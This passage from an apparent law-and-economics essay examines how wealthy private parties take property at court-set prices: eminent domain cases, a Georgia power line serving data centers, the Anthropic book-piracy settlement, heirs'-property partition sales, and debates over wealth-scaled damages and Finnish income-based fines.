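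An injunction's main weakness is that it may come too late. When judges weigh the cost of undoing a project against the harm to its neighbours, a taker strengthens its case by spending more before the trial. The £250 million that made demolition look disproportionate in *Cooper* was mostly the cost of replacing a building the developer had chosen to put up. Smith's warning about defendants who rush to build, and Fancourt's about cynical defendants, reduce this advantage, but applying them requires proof of what the taker knew and intended.

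An owner can try to prevent the problem by asking for a temporary injunction before work begins. But the court will usually require her to promise to compensate the developer for the delay if she loses at trial. For a £225 million tower, that compensation could easily be more than her flat is worth.

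## Who takes and pays today, and from whom?

Wealthy private parties who get property without the holder's consent usually rely on somebody else's legal power, since even a person with $100 billion cannot condemn his neighbour's house. A city may take land for a developer, or a utility may take it for a power line that mainly serves a few large customers. A rich co-owner can ask a court to order a sale of the shared property. In copyright, a company can copy a work first and negotiate with the owners after they sue.

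### From mill dams to *Kelo*

Private takers existed before the United States did. In the early eighteenth century, Massachusetts began to let landowners who dammed a stream for a mill flood the fields upstream if they paid for the damage. Other colonies and states passed similar laws, known as Mill Acts. The first mills mostly ground grain and had to serve any farmer who came, but by the nineteenth century, textile manufacturers that could choose their customers were using the same Acts. The US Supreme Court upheld New Hampshire's version in 1885, in a case about a dam owned by the Amoskeag company. New Hampshire required mill owners to pay one and a half times the damage, and the extra half gave the people upstream something for losing the power to refuse.

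The US Constitution allows takings only for "public use", but in the twentieth century the Supreme Court accepted almost any public purpose. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), it let Washington clear a poor neighbourhood, including a department store in good condition, and pass the land to private developers. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), it let Hawaii transfer land from large landowners to the tenants who lived on it, at a time when 72 private owners held 47 per cent of the state's land. The broad reading of "public use" has sometimes worked against the very rich.

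Eminent domain has more often helped large companies. In 1981 Detroit cleared a neighbourhood called Poletown, home to about 4,200 people, so that General Motors could build a car factory. Michigan's highest court approved the taking but rejected that reasoning in 2004.

A year later, the US Supreme Court decided *Kelo v. City of New London*. The drug company Pfizer was building a $300 million research centre in New London, Connecticut, and the city wanted a hotel, offices and new homes on 90 acres next door. Nine owners refused to sell. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since she was born in 1918. A private non-profit corporation used the city's power to take the houses and planned to lease some of the land to a developer for $1 a year.

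The city won by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that economic development under a carefully considered plan was a public purpose, though a city could not take land just to benefit a particular private party. Justice O'Connor thought this limit meant little, because almost any more profitable use of land brings the public some benefit. She expected the winners to be people with unusual political influence, including large corporations. Her objection is serious when the takers are very rich, because a billionaire's project will nearly always promise more tax revenue than the houses it replaces.

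The project failed. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the land stood empty for well over a decade. Susette Kelo, for whom the case is named, settled for about $442,000, compared with an appraisal of $123,000 in 2000. Public anger probably raised her settlement more than the law did.

Stevens had pointed out that states could set stricter limits, and about 45 of them passed reforms. Somin, who has studied these laws, thinks many are weak because they still allow takings of "blighted" land and define blight so loosely that almost any area qualifies. Some states raised the compensation instead. Michigan now requires 125 per cent of market value when a government takes someone's main home. At that rate, the $400,000 house in the earlier example would bring $500,000, the lowest price its owner would accept.

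The Supreme Court has so far left *Kelo* in place. In March 2025 it declined to hear a case from Utica, New York, in which a county agency had condemned one developer's land so that a rival's medical building could use it for parking.

### A power line for data centers

Under Georgia's 2006 reform, economic development is not a public use, but providing land for public utilities is. State law also lets electricity companies condemn land for their lines. Georgia Power, the state's largest utility and a private company with shareholders, therefore has the power to take land.

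In a letter to residents, Georgia Power (2025) announced a 35-mile, 500-kilovolt line from a new substation in Fayette County, south-west of Atlanta, to Plant Wansley in Heard County. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* reports that the company needs more than 300 parcels of land for the line. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 30 homes are in its path. The company plans to start clearing land in early 2027 and to finish the line in the second quarter of 2028.

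Most owners will keep their homes and lose part of their land. Georgia Power's *Land Acquisition* says the company typically asks for an easement, a right to build and maintain equipment on land that the owner still owns. An easement can still take away most of what an owner cares about. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026) describes Rachael Maszk, who moved with her husband to a secluded two-acre property in Fayette County to raise a family. In March 2026, Georgia Power asked for an easement over about a third of it. The couple had bought the house for the woods behind it, which towers would replace. They asked the company to buy the whole property instead, and Maszk estimated she was spending at least two hours a day on the dispute.

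The company has not published its offers, so outsiders cannot compare them with market values. A spokesman, Jacob Hawkins, told the newspaper that the company often pays "well above market value" and uses eminent domain as a last resort, in less than 1 per cent of its land transactions. Owners in the other transactions may also have sold unwillingly, because an owner who expects to lose in court will accept an offer that she would refuse if she could keep her land. The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* describes neighbours who sold their houses before the company could take them.

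Publicity seems to have helped one family, giving them leverage that most of the other owners lacked. Ansley Brown, whose mother's house was due for demolition, posted a video about it that drew more than 3.7 million views. Politicians took up the case, including the local congressman, Brian Jack, whose office contacted the company. By late July the company had reached an agreement with Brown's mother on terms it did not disclose.

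#### Who benefits?

CBS News reports a company estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the line's power will help serve data centers, with the rest going to homes and other businesses. When Hong asked, a company representative could not confirm the figure. Hawkins said the line does not serve any single customer and will make the whole grid more reliable.

Two of Georgia's largest data center projects lie along the route. One belongs to QTS, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, and Microsoft leases its first building for AI. Georgia Power supplies QTS but, as of May 2026, had no contract with the other project, Prologis's Project Sail. Prologis says it chose a site beside an existing power plant to avoid needing new lines across the county.

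Niki Vanderslice, the head of Fayette County's development authority, said extra power infrastructure was needed because QTS had picked a different electricity supplier from the one the county expected. She thought everyone would gain from a sturdier grid. But her account also shows how a wealthy company that has no power to take land itself can cause takings by signing up as a customer of a utility, which then has to find land for the wires.

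Shavell's argument for compulsion is strong here, because a power line needs an unbroken strip of land. Even if each of the 300 owners were 95 per cent likely to accept an offer, the chance that all of them would accept is about one in five million.

This argument explains why the company needs the power to take, but not why the owners should receive only market value. Paying an extra $100,000 for each of 300 parcels would cost $30 million, or 3 per cent of the planned $1 billion cost of Project Peach, a data center proposed near the same route. Neither Georgia's definition of public use nor the usual measure of compensation requires the largest beneficiaries to share their gain with the people whose land they need.

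Under *Kelo*, an owner would struggle to show that the line has no public purpose, because a utility has to serve the public and some of the power will go to ordinary customers. An owner who settles never gets a ruling on that question. The lawsuit that nearly 20 residents brought in Coweta County in 2026 was about the county's decision to rezone about 800 acres for Project Sail, not about public purpose. Greg Dolezal, a state senator running for lieutenant governor, called eminent domain for data centers "absurd", but a ban would have to change how the 2006 law treats utilities.

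Similar disputes have started elsewhere. The Advance reports that Georgia Power told residents of Toombs County, in south-east Georgia, about another 500-kilovolt line, 45 to 65 miles long, and about its intention to use eminent domain. In June 2025 a federal judge in Maryland let the developer of a 67-mile line survey private land without the owners' permission. That line would help meet demand from data centers, among others. David Needham, a lawyer for owners on the Ashley Park–Wansley route, told the Atlanta newspaper that he expects more such cases.

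### Who loses, and how much?

Individual cases attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to who usually loses. A few studies have looked at larger numbers of takings.

Munch, whose theoretical argument about land assembly appeared earlier, also studied the prices Chicago paid for urban renewal land in the 1960s. She estimated from property characteristics what each parcel would have sold for in a voluntary sale, then compared that with the price the city paid. Owners of cheap properties tended to get less than market value, and owners of expensive ones more. By her estimates, the owner of a $7,000 parcel got about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 parcel got roughly its full value, and the owner of a $40,000 parcel got perhaps two or three times its value.

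Legal costs could explain the pattern, since the owner of a cheap property has too little at stake to threaten a trial. But if the cheapest buildings were in worse repair than the data showed, Munch would have overestimated their value, and fair payments would look too low. The study is also fifty years old and covers one city.

Yun-chien Chang's *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (2010) used a similar method with better sales data to examine settlements with owners in New York City from 1990 to 2002. More than half the owners received less than market value, about 40 per cent received more, and fewer than one in ten received close to it. The legal standard therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of what any particular owner received. Because these were settlements, they do not show what judges would have awarded. Statistical estimates of a single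 property's value are also always rough, so some of the apparent errors in payment may be errors in the estimates.

Both studies compare payments with market value. If owners typically value their homes at more than that, some who seemed overpaid may still have received less than their homes were worth to them.

In *Testing O'Connor and Thomas*, Dick Carpenter and John Ross (2009) tested the predictions of two dissenting justices in *Kelo* that poor and minority communities would suffer most. They used the 2000 census to compare the residents of 184 areas where governments had authorised eminent domain for private development with those of the surrounding communities.

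| | Areas open to takings | Surrounding communities |
|---|---|---|
| Members of racial or ethnic minorities | 58% | 45% |
| Living in poverty | 25% | 16% |
| Median income | about $19,000 | about $23,000 |

The differences are substantial, but they do not show that officials chose areas because poor people or minorities lived there. Developers look for cheap land, and laws against blight direct them to run-down neighbourhoods. The study also counts everyone who lived in an area where takings were possible, including people who kept their homes. Many residents were tenants, who often get little or none of the compensation paid for a building. Carpenter and Ross worked with the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Susette Kelo, so they had a side in the debate, but others can easily check their census figures.

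More recent work by Daniel Chen and Susan Yeh provides better evidence that takings themselves harm minorities. In the United States, chance largely determines which appeal judges hear a case, and some judges favour governments in takings disputes more than others do. Chen and Yeh compared places whose cases went to different judges and found that rulings in favour of takings increased both economic growth and racial inequality. However, their findings cover many kinds of takings, including those for ordinary public works.

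These studies suggest that people with less money are more exposed to takings and may get worse prices. None of them measures the wealth of whoever ended up with the land, so they can't show whether a very rich beneficiary makes the outcome worse.

### Anthropic's pirated books

A company can also take intellectual property without any official power. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites in 2021 and 2022, though it could have bought them. Judge William Alsup, who heard the authors' lawsuit against the company, found in his *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that it preferred piracy to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

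Copyright is normally a property right in the sense used here, since an author may refuse to let anyone copy her book, but the law makes an exception for "fair use". Judge Alsup ruled that this exception covered training AI models on the authors' books and scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought, but not building a permanent library of pirated copies. If other courts agree, an AI company can train on a lawfully bought copy without getting the author's consent or paying her a court-set price. It pays only for the book, and if it buys a used copy, she gets none of that money.

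The settlement therefore concerns piracy. The two sides agreed on the sum and a judge only reviewed it, so this is not a true case of a take-and-pay rule. But the threat of a court award shaped the agreement so heavily that it is a good test of how a rich company responds to such a threat.

#### How the law produced $1.5 billion

An author's provable loss from one pirated copy might be little more than the price of a book. US copyright law lets owners who registered their works in time ask instead for statutory damages, an amount per work that a jury picks from a range set by law. Alsup explained in the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that an award could have ranged from $200 per work, if Anthropic had reasonably believed it was acting lawfully, to $150,000, if it had infringed wilfully.

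Hardly anyone would bring a complex lawsuit for $750, the usual minimum and the most common award. But Alsup let three authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, covering 482,460 works. The table shows the total at different amounts per work. The $20 book price is an assumption.

| Amount per work | Where it comes from | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Buying one copy | $9.6 million |
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
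| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| about $3,100 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes how Anthropic suddenly faced theoretical liability of more than $70 billion. The parties settled in August 2025, before a trial due in December. A 2.1 per cent chance of the maximum award would have meant an expected cost of $1.5 billion, not counting the chance of a smaller award.

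The authors also had reasons to settle. A jury might have found for Anthropic or awarded low damages, and the company was already trying to appeal the decision letting the authors sue as a class. Judges may also reduce an enormous award to a large class on constitutional grounds. The Authors Guild warned its members that courts rarely grant the maximum.

#### The final terms

A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the total. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 per work after legal fees and costs. Authors typically share the money equally with their publishers. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, could expect about $21 million.

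Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners give up their claims over past copying, but not claims about what Anthropic's models produce or about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The judge refused objectors' requests for a larger sum, a licensing scheme and the deletion of AI models. Anthropic said it had not used any files from the two pirate libraries in the settlement to train its commercially released models.

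The first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic had until 2027 to pay the last instalment, but Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the IPO brought the deadline forward. Two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the legal fees, and one copyright owner has appealed the terms.

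Owners could refuse the settlement by opting out of the class before a deadline, and 350 valid requests removed 1,802 works. They had more choice than a landowner facing eminent domain, but opting out only preserved their right to sue and did not get anyone's book back from Anthropic. Owners who did nothing lost their claims, even if they never applied for the money.

#### A price or a penalty?

The payment was a penalty relative to what Anthropic took, because it was about 150 times the assumed cost of buying each book. Even spread over all seven million files, many of which were duplicates or fell outside the class, $1.5 billion comes to more than $200 a copy. Anthropic also had to give up the files, whereas the cement company in *Boomer* could keep sending out dust once it had paid.

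The settlement looks more like a price when measured against Anthropic's wealth. *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (The Conference Board, 2025) reports that critics noted $1.5 billion was less than 1 per cent of the company's $183 billion valuation and might not deter others. If having the books early raised that valuation by even 1 per cent, the gain exceeded the payment. Nobody knows whether it did, and neither the statutory range nor the settlement required anyone to measure the gain.

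However, the company's behaviour suggests that the threat of liability had some effect. Alsup found that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In 2024, months before the authors sued, it hired a former Google executive to find another source, and it went on to spend many millions of dollars on printed books. But it kept the pirated files, which it had already been able to use for years. Uncertainty about the amount it might owe probably mattered as much as the amount itself. In 2021 Anthropic could not have known that piracy would cost it $3,000 a book rather than $150,000.

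The Anthropic settlement's figure of $3,000 per work is now public, and later defendants can plan around it. Some owners are trying to raise it. Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money* covers a suit against several companies by a group that includes the journalist John Carreyrou. The group left the settlement and wants $150,000 per work, calling $3,000 "just 2%" of the legal maximum. Writer Beware reports that by July 2026 about 100 authors and publishers who had left the settlement had filed further suits.

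The rule on training is also unsettled. Two days after Alsup's decision in 2025, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, ruled in favour of Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had presented the wrong arguments. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because AI models could flood the market with competing works. If higher courts accept his view, authors could again refuse to let companies train on their books, and companies that did so anyway would risk damages on a similar scale.

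### Buying into a family's land

A rich buyer can also use co-ownership to get property from people who don't want to sell. If several people own land together, any of them can usually ask a court to divide it. If the land is too small to divide fairly, the court may order all of it sold and split the proceeds. Somebody who buys a small share from one distant relative can thus force the rest of the family to sell. Families who pass land down without wills are especially vulnerable to these forced sales, because the number of co-owners grows with each generation. Many Black families in the American South have lost their land this way.

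In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, bought an estate of about 700 acres on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The estate enclosed small plots that the Hawaiian kingdom had granted to native farmers in the nineteenth century, and hundreds of the farmers' descendants might each have owned a tiny share. His companies bought some of these shares. In December 2016 they filed eight suits to establish who owned the rest and, if necessary, have the court sell the plots at auction. After protests, Zuckerberg dropped the suits in January 2017 and wrote in a local newspaper that he had made a mistake. Carlos Andrade, a retired professor and co-owner who had joined one of the suits, continued it, and the court ordered an auction in 2019.

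An auction avoids the problem of an official price that is too low, but it favours whoever has the most money. It also favours whoever already has the largest share, because a co-owner who wins pays only for the shares he doesn't own. Suppose a rich buyer has acquired 40 per cent of a plot and a cousin owns 1 per cent. At a price of $1 million, the rich buyer would have to pay $600,000 for the rest of the plot, and the cousin would have to pay $990,000.

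The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act, a 2010 model law that more than 20 states have adopted, changes this procedure for inherited family land. Hawaii's version took effect in January 2017, days after Zuckerberg's companies sued. When a co-owner asks for a sale, the court first has the land valued. The other co-owners can then buy that co-owner's share at the official value. If nobody does, the court must divide the land unless that would seriously harm the co-owners as a group, and it has to consider the family's attachment to the place. If the land must still be sold, a broker normally has to offer it on the open market, which should bring a better price than a quick auction.

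The Act instead lets the relatives take and pay. In the example, if the court valued the plot at $1 million, they could take the rich buyer's 40 per cent share for $400,000 whether or not he agreed to the price. If he had bought only 5 per cent, they would need $50,000. This protects them only if they can raise the money in time, and only against a co-owner who goes to court. A patient buyer can stay out of court and keep making offers to one relative after another until few are left.

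## Should the price rise with the taker's wealth, or should taxes do the work?

A court could charge a very rich taker more than an ordinary one for the same house. A price of $400,000 would not deter a man with $100 billion, but $4 billion might. Calabresi and Melamed discussed lowering the price for poor takers but did not propose raising it for rich ones. Many economists have since argued that prices should ignore wealth, and that a society that wants more equality should get it through taxes.

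### Why charge everyone the same?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, give the standard argument for redistributing through taxes. Suppose high earners pay income tax at 30 per cent, and a legal rule takes another 1 per cent of their income and gives it to the poor. A high earner keeps 69 cents of each extra dollar, just as he would under a 31 per cent income tax, so the rule discourages work just as much as the tax would. But the rule also distorts the conduct it governs. If a rich driver has to pay more than the harm he causes, he will take precautions that cost more than the accidents they prevent. The tax raises the same money without this additional waste.

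In the longer example, which concerns accidents, each person's accident costs come to $1,000 when everyone who causes an accident pays for the harm. That total is the cost of precautions, injuries and damages paid, minus damages received. A redistributive rule makes the rich pay higher damages and the poor lower ones. The table shows that a change in the income tax can leave everyone with the same total bill as under the redistributive rule. In the table, a negative tax is a payment from the government.

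| Income | Redistributive rule: accident costs | Redistributive rule: tax | Ordinary rule: accident costs | Ordinary rule: adjusted tax | Total under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | −$2,000 | $1,000 | −$2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $33,333 | $1,000 | $4,667 | $1,000 | $4,667 | $5,667 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

People have the same reason to work under both systems because the totals are the same at every income. But if incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the adjusted tax raises $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. The redistributive rule lost that extra $250 by making the rich too careful and the poor too careless. The government can return the money to the public and leave everyone better off.

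Kaplow and Shavell add that taxes reach all the rich and all the poor, whereas damages reach only the few people who end up in a lawsuit. They also note that if the two sides have a contract, its price usually adjusts to cancel the rule's effect. And a rule that favours plaintiffs because they are usually poorer will sometimes take money from a poor defendant and give it to a rich plaintiff.

The proof assumes that people notice that the legal rule takes more from them as they earn more, that they are equally good at avoiding accidents, and that how careful they are does not affect how much they work. Most importantly, it assumes that the government can change the tax.

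The argument implies that every taker, however rich, should pay $500,000 for a house that its owner would sell for $500,000. If the price were $4 billion, a man who values the house at $50 million would not take it, and $49.5 million of potential gain would be wasted. But the waste is less certain than in the accident example, because he could still offer to buy the house.

### Can a legal rule redistribute more cheaply?

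In *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, Sanchirico (1997) accepts that damages should not depend on the incomes of the two people in court, but denies that courts should therefore aim only at efficiency. A rule can apply to everyone in the same way and still help the less well-off if people differ in how often they cause accidents.

Sanchirico's main point is that a small departure from the efficient rule loses very little efficiency. Suppose an accident does $10,000 of harm and the court sets damages at $10,100. The only wasteful precautions this encourages cost between $10,000 and $10,100 per accident avoided, so each wastes at most $100. For every accident that still happens, the injurer pays the victim an extra $100. If injurers tend to be better off than victims, the gain in equality should outweigh the small loss in efficiency.

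Kaplow and Shavell reply in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (2000) that such adjustments could just as easily favour the rich. They imagine rich people's yachts colliding with poor fishermen's boats. Some of the yacht owners are clumsy, which makes them worse off than other rich people because they also damage their own belongings. The government can't tell who is clumsy, but it knows that clumsy people cause more accidents. By Sanchirico's logic, it should lower the damages that yacht owners pay and compensate the fishermen through the tax system. If the fishermen were the clumsy ones, damages should go up instead. To know which way to adjust damages, a court would need to know how skill at avoiding accidents relates to the ability to earn, but it can't observe either one.

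This is a good answer to the assumption that helping the less well-off always means higher damages for the rich, but it does not show that the efficient rule is best. *Deconstructing the New Efficiency Rationale* (Sanchirico, 2001) also objects to counting distortions, because one can offset another. Kaplow and Shavell agree that this can happen. For example, higher damages for yacht accidents might lead the rich to sail less and work more, which would partly offset the income tax's effect on work. But Kaplow and Shavell think a tax on yachts would usually do this better.

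Liscow suggests changing who has the right in the first place. A legislature might make factories pay for all the harm from their smoke, or only for harm caused by negligence. In a simple model, factories pollute equally under both rules, because they take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The rules differ only in who bears the remaining loss. If factory owners are richer than their neighbours, making them pay for all of it helps the poor without distorting pollution. It also doesn't discourage an owner from earning more, because the rule ignores his income. By contrast, each extra dollar of tax wastes between 17 and 56 cents, according to a widely cited estimate.

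The model assumes that nobody moves house or closes a factory in response. It also works only for large groups. Liscow acknowledges that when a group consists of one person, the rule becomes an income tax on that person, and Kaplow and Shavell's objection applies.

Liscow's argument therefore supports treating all owners more generously if takers are usually richer than the people they take from, but it doesn't support charging one billionaire a special price. A rule like Michigan's, which adds 25% to the price of a main home, would give the owner of the $400,000 house an extra $100,000, but that would cost a taker with $100 billion only another millionth of his fortune.

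### A fortune that taxes barely touch

The argument for leaving redistribution to taxes is weaker if the taker pays little tax. In the United States, the income tax generally does not apply to gains on shares until the owner sells them. A founder whose shares gain $10 billion in a year may owe nothing on that gain, and can borrow against the shares to pay the court-set price for other people's houses.

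Kaplow and Shavell reply that their proof does not depend on a perfect tax system. It starts from whatever taxes exist and shows that some change to them would do better than a redistributive legal rule. If the income tax misses a fortune, the government could tax wealth or spending instead. Such taxes would discourage saving, but so would a court-set price that rose with wealth. They also doubt that a court in a private lawsuit could find out a person's true income better than a tax authority could.

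But the proof shows only that a better tax is possible. As Sanchirico notes, Scott Shapiro and Edward McClennen have objected that the argument relies on other parts of the state to redistribute wealth quite aggressively, and the state may not do so. Kaplow and Shavell decline to discuss whether courts should make up for a legislature's failures, though they doubt that courts could redistribute much before legislators noticed. They are probably right about a general programme of redistribution, but higher prices for a handful of very rich takers might attract less opposition than a wealth tax, since a rich person could avoid them by not taking anything.

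A tax also does little for the owner who loses her house. A 1 per cent tax on $100 billion would raise $1 billion, or about $3 for each person in the United States. If that money were shared equally, an owner whom the court underpaid by $100,000 would get about $3 of it.

An ordinary tax would not make a court-set price an effective restraint either. The next table uses the earlier logarithmic model to show how much a man who starts with $100 billion would have to want the $400,000 house after taxes of different sizes.

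| Share of fortune taxed away | Wealth left | Benefit needed to take the house |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 0.000004 |
| 50% | $50 billion | 0.000008 |
| 90% | $10 billion | 0.00004 |
| 99% | $1 billion | 0.0004 |
| 99.999% | $1 million | 0.51 |

Even after losing 99 per cent of his money, the very rich taker would take the house for a benefit less than a thousandth of what a millionaire would need. Kaplow and Shavell would not object as long as he pays for the owner's whole loss, because they think a taker who covers the harm should go ahead. Their argument is strong when that condition is met. If courts award owners too little, it supports raising the price to the owner's true loss for every taker. It does not address the objection that an owner should be able to refuse.

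### Should a court know how rich the defendant is?

Scholars have debated the narrower question of whether a defendant's wealth should affect liability. Arlen (1992), in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, argued that it should when people are risk-averse. In her model, as in the logarithmic one, an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so making a rich injurer pay more raises total welfare.

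Kaplow and Shavell object that this model presents a transfer of wealth as a theory of deterrence. Taken to its conclusion, they say, it would have courts set damages that leave the injurer and the victim equally rich. A victim who was richer than the injurer would have to pay him.

A 1995 article by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson reconciles the two positions. According to Curran's *Optimal Techniques of Redistribution* (1997), they consider three goals: a fair distribution of wealth, the lowest total cost of accidents, and a good reason for injurers to be careful. Policymakers may be able to set the standard of care, the damages, and a separate payment between injurer and victim that does not depend on whether an accident happens. If they can set all three and people can insure fully, the separate payment can handle distribution, and the injurer's wealth should not affect the standard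 of care. If they can set only the standard of care, it has to serve all three goals, and the injurer's wealth matters. Arlen had implicitly assumed this second situation.

For a very rich taker, the separate payment would in practice be a tax. A court has less reason to consider his fortune if the state taxes it effectively, but Arlen's assumption is closer to the truth if the state does not.

American courts have long allowed juries to consider a defendant's wealth when setting punitive damages. Kenneth Abraham and John Jeffries argued in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* (1989) that courts should exclude this evidence from private lawsuits because wealth is irrelevant to deterrence and evidence of it encourages jurors to punish a defendant for who he is. Jurors may also assume that a rich defendant with many business dealings has done the same thing to other people, and punish him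 for those unproven wrongs.

Their point about deterrence is right for a taker who wants only profit, since an expected award larger than the profit should stop him however rich he is. But a richer taker will pay more for a view or a shortcut he wants for himself, so a jury trying to stop him would need some idea of his wealth. The worry about unproved wrongs remains serious, although a court could reduce it by letting jurors hear about the defendant's wealth only after they find him liable.

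A very rich taker could keep his wealth out of the case by acting through a company with only $1 million. If the jury awarded $5 million, the company would go bankrupt and the victim would collect $1 million at most. Courts sometimes make the owner of a sham company pay its debts, but they usually treat a company as separate from its owners.

### Fines that depend on income

Calabresi and Melamed left open whether a criminal penalty should depend on the offender's wealth. Finland has linked fines to income since 1921. The government wanted to treat rich and poor alike and to keep fines from losing value when prices rose.

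Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, describes how the system applies to speeding. A driver who exceeds the limit by up to 20 km/h pays a fixed amount of at most €200. Above that, the police impose a number of "day-fines", from 1 to 120, depending on the speed. The value of one day-fine is

(monthly net income − €255) ÷ 60 − €3 for each dependant

The total has no upper limit but can't fall below €200. In 2019 the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received a fine of €120,680. The table shows the formula's results for drivers without dependants who receive 12 day-fines, a typical number for someone just above the threshold. The last two rows are for a hypothetical person with a fortune of €100 billion.

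| Driver | Monthly net income | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the poorest quarter | €1,105 | €200 |
| Average for the richest quarter | €4,062 | €761 |
| €100 billion fortune that pays 5% a year | €417 million | €83 million |
| €100 billion fortune, income from a salary only | €8,000 | €1,549 |

A fine of €83 million might make even a very rich person slow down. But the formula uses income, so a billionaire whose shares pay no dividends, and who sells none of them, could speed for €1,549. According to a 2015 Guardian article quoted by Truth or Fiction, Finnish drivers used to lie to the police about their income, until officers could check tax returns at the roadside. Those checks prevent lies but don't help when an accurate tax return shows only a small salary. The police also consider only the driver's income, so a billionaire could have a chauffeur drive and pay the chauffeur's fine,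 though the chauffeur might lose his licence.

To find out whether the fines work, Kaila linked speed-camera tickets to tax records. If drivers understood the system, many of them, especially high earners, should stay just below the speed at which fines begin to depend on income. Kaila found no sign of this at any income level. By contrast, an earlier study in Germany, where fines are the same for everyone, found that drivers stay just below the speeds at which fines jump.

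Finnish drivers did respond to larger fines after being caught. Kaila compared drivers just above the speed threshold for a larger fine with those just below it, who had driven almost as fast but paid about €200 less on average. The larger fine reduced reoffending by about 15 per cent over the next six months, but the effect was no longer statistically significant by 12 months. The share who reoffended within six months fell by 4.5 percentage points in the richest quarter, where the fine rose by about €500, and barely changed in the poorest quarter, where it rose by about €50.

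Kaila's explanation is that drivers do not know the schedule and learn about it from their own fines. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a billionaire would decide whether to take a house, since his lawyers would tell him the price beforehand. It better supports the claim that a penalty must be large relative to a rich person's income to change his behaviour. The sample also contains ordinary high earners, and nobody has tested such fines on people with $100 billion.

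Income-based fines are easier on the poor. Kaila estimates that a fixed increase of €215 at the threshold would deter reoffending as well overall as the income-based fine does. But drivers in the poorest quarter would then pay about 40 per cent of a month's net income for the offence, compared with about 25 per cent now.

Payne and Kaila, in *Income-Based Fines*, ask what could justify Finland's income-based speeding fines. They find that the social cost of speeding is, if anything, lower when the offender is rich, so the harm does not justify a higher fine. They also test reasoning like Sanchirico's, that a fine can help an income tax to redistribute if a taste for speeding reveals something about a person's ability to earn. After removing the effect of income itself on driving, they find that people with this taste tend to earn less, which would justify a lower fine for the rich. Kaplow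 and Shavell's warning that such adjustments could favour the rich therefore seems to hold for a real penalty.

Finns seem to value income-based fines anyway. In a survey, respondents were willing on average to give up €144 million of government revenue to have them. But they did not care how steeply the fines rose with income. Payne and Kaila conclude that fines should depend somewhat on income but need not reach the extremes seen in Finland.

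### A price that cancels out wealth

A price could also rise with wealth to measure how much the taker wants the thing, rather than to punish. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt discuss how societies allocate goods too scarce for everyone to have. According to Kirkus Reviews, most of their examples come from medicine, and the methods they compare include free and manipulated markets. One way to manipulate a market is to adjust prices to offset differences in wealth, so that a poor person who badly needs a treatment can outbid a rich person who only slightly wants it.

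In the logarithmic model, two people who want a thing equally would give up the same share of their wealth for it, so a neutral price is a fixed percentage of the taker's wealth. If a taker with $1 million has to pay $400,000 for a house, a taker with $100 billion has to pay $40 billion. He would take the house only if he wanted it as much as a millionaire willing to pay $400,000 for it, so in practice he almost never would.

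If the owner received the $40 billion, people would try to own houses in the taker's way. The law could instead give her $500,000 and the rest to the state. It would also need a minimum price, because a taker with $10,000 would otherwise get the house for $4,000.

For a single house, a price of $40 billion has nearly the same effect as a property rule. The rich man would not pay it, but if he valued the house at $50 million, he could still offer the owner $1 million or $25 million, and she could refuse. A property rule gives her the same protection without anyone having to value his fortune. The high price would do more harm when a project needs land from hundreds of owners. A rich developer could not afford to take the land and could not easily buy every parcel, so holdouts would block useful projects, which is the problem that justifies liability rules.

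The rule would also be easy to avoid. A man with $100 billion could divide it among 100,000 companies with $1 million each. If the price depended only on the company's wealth, each could take a $400,000 house for 40 per cent of its wealth, so he would get 100,000 houses for the $40 billion he would otherwise pay for one. He could also pay a millionaire to take the house and sell it to him.

To prevent this, a court would have to look at who paid for the taking and who ended up with the property. That is hard when one man owns everything, and harder when a company has thousands of shareholders. Liscow suggests that a legislature might use the shareholders' average income, but acknowledges that this could be rough. Charging a company more may also fail to reach its rich owners because, as Kaplow and Shavell point out, it can raise prices for customers and lower wages for workers.

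### Letting owners set the price

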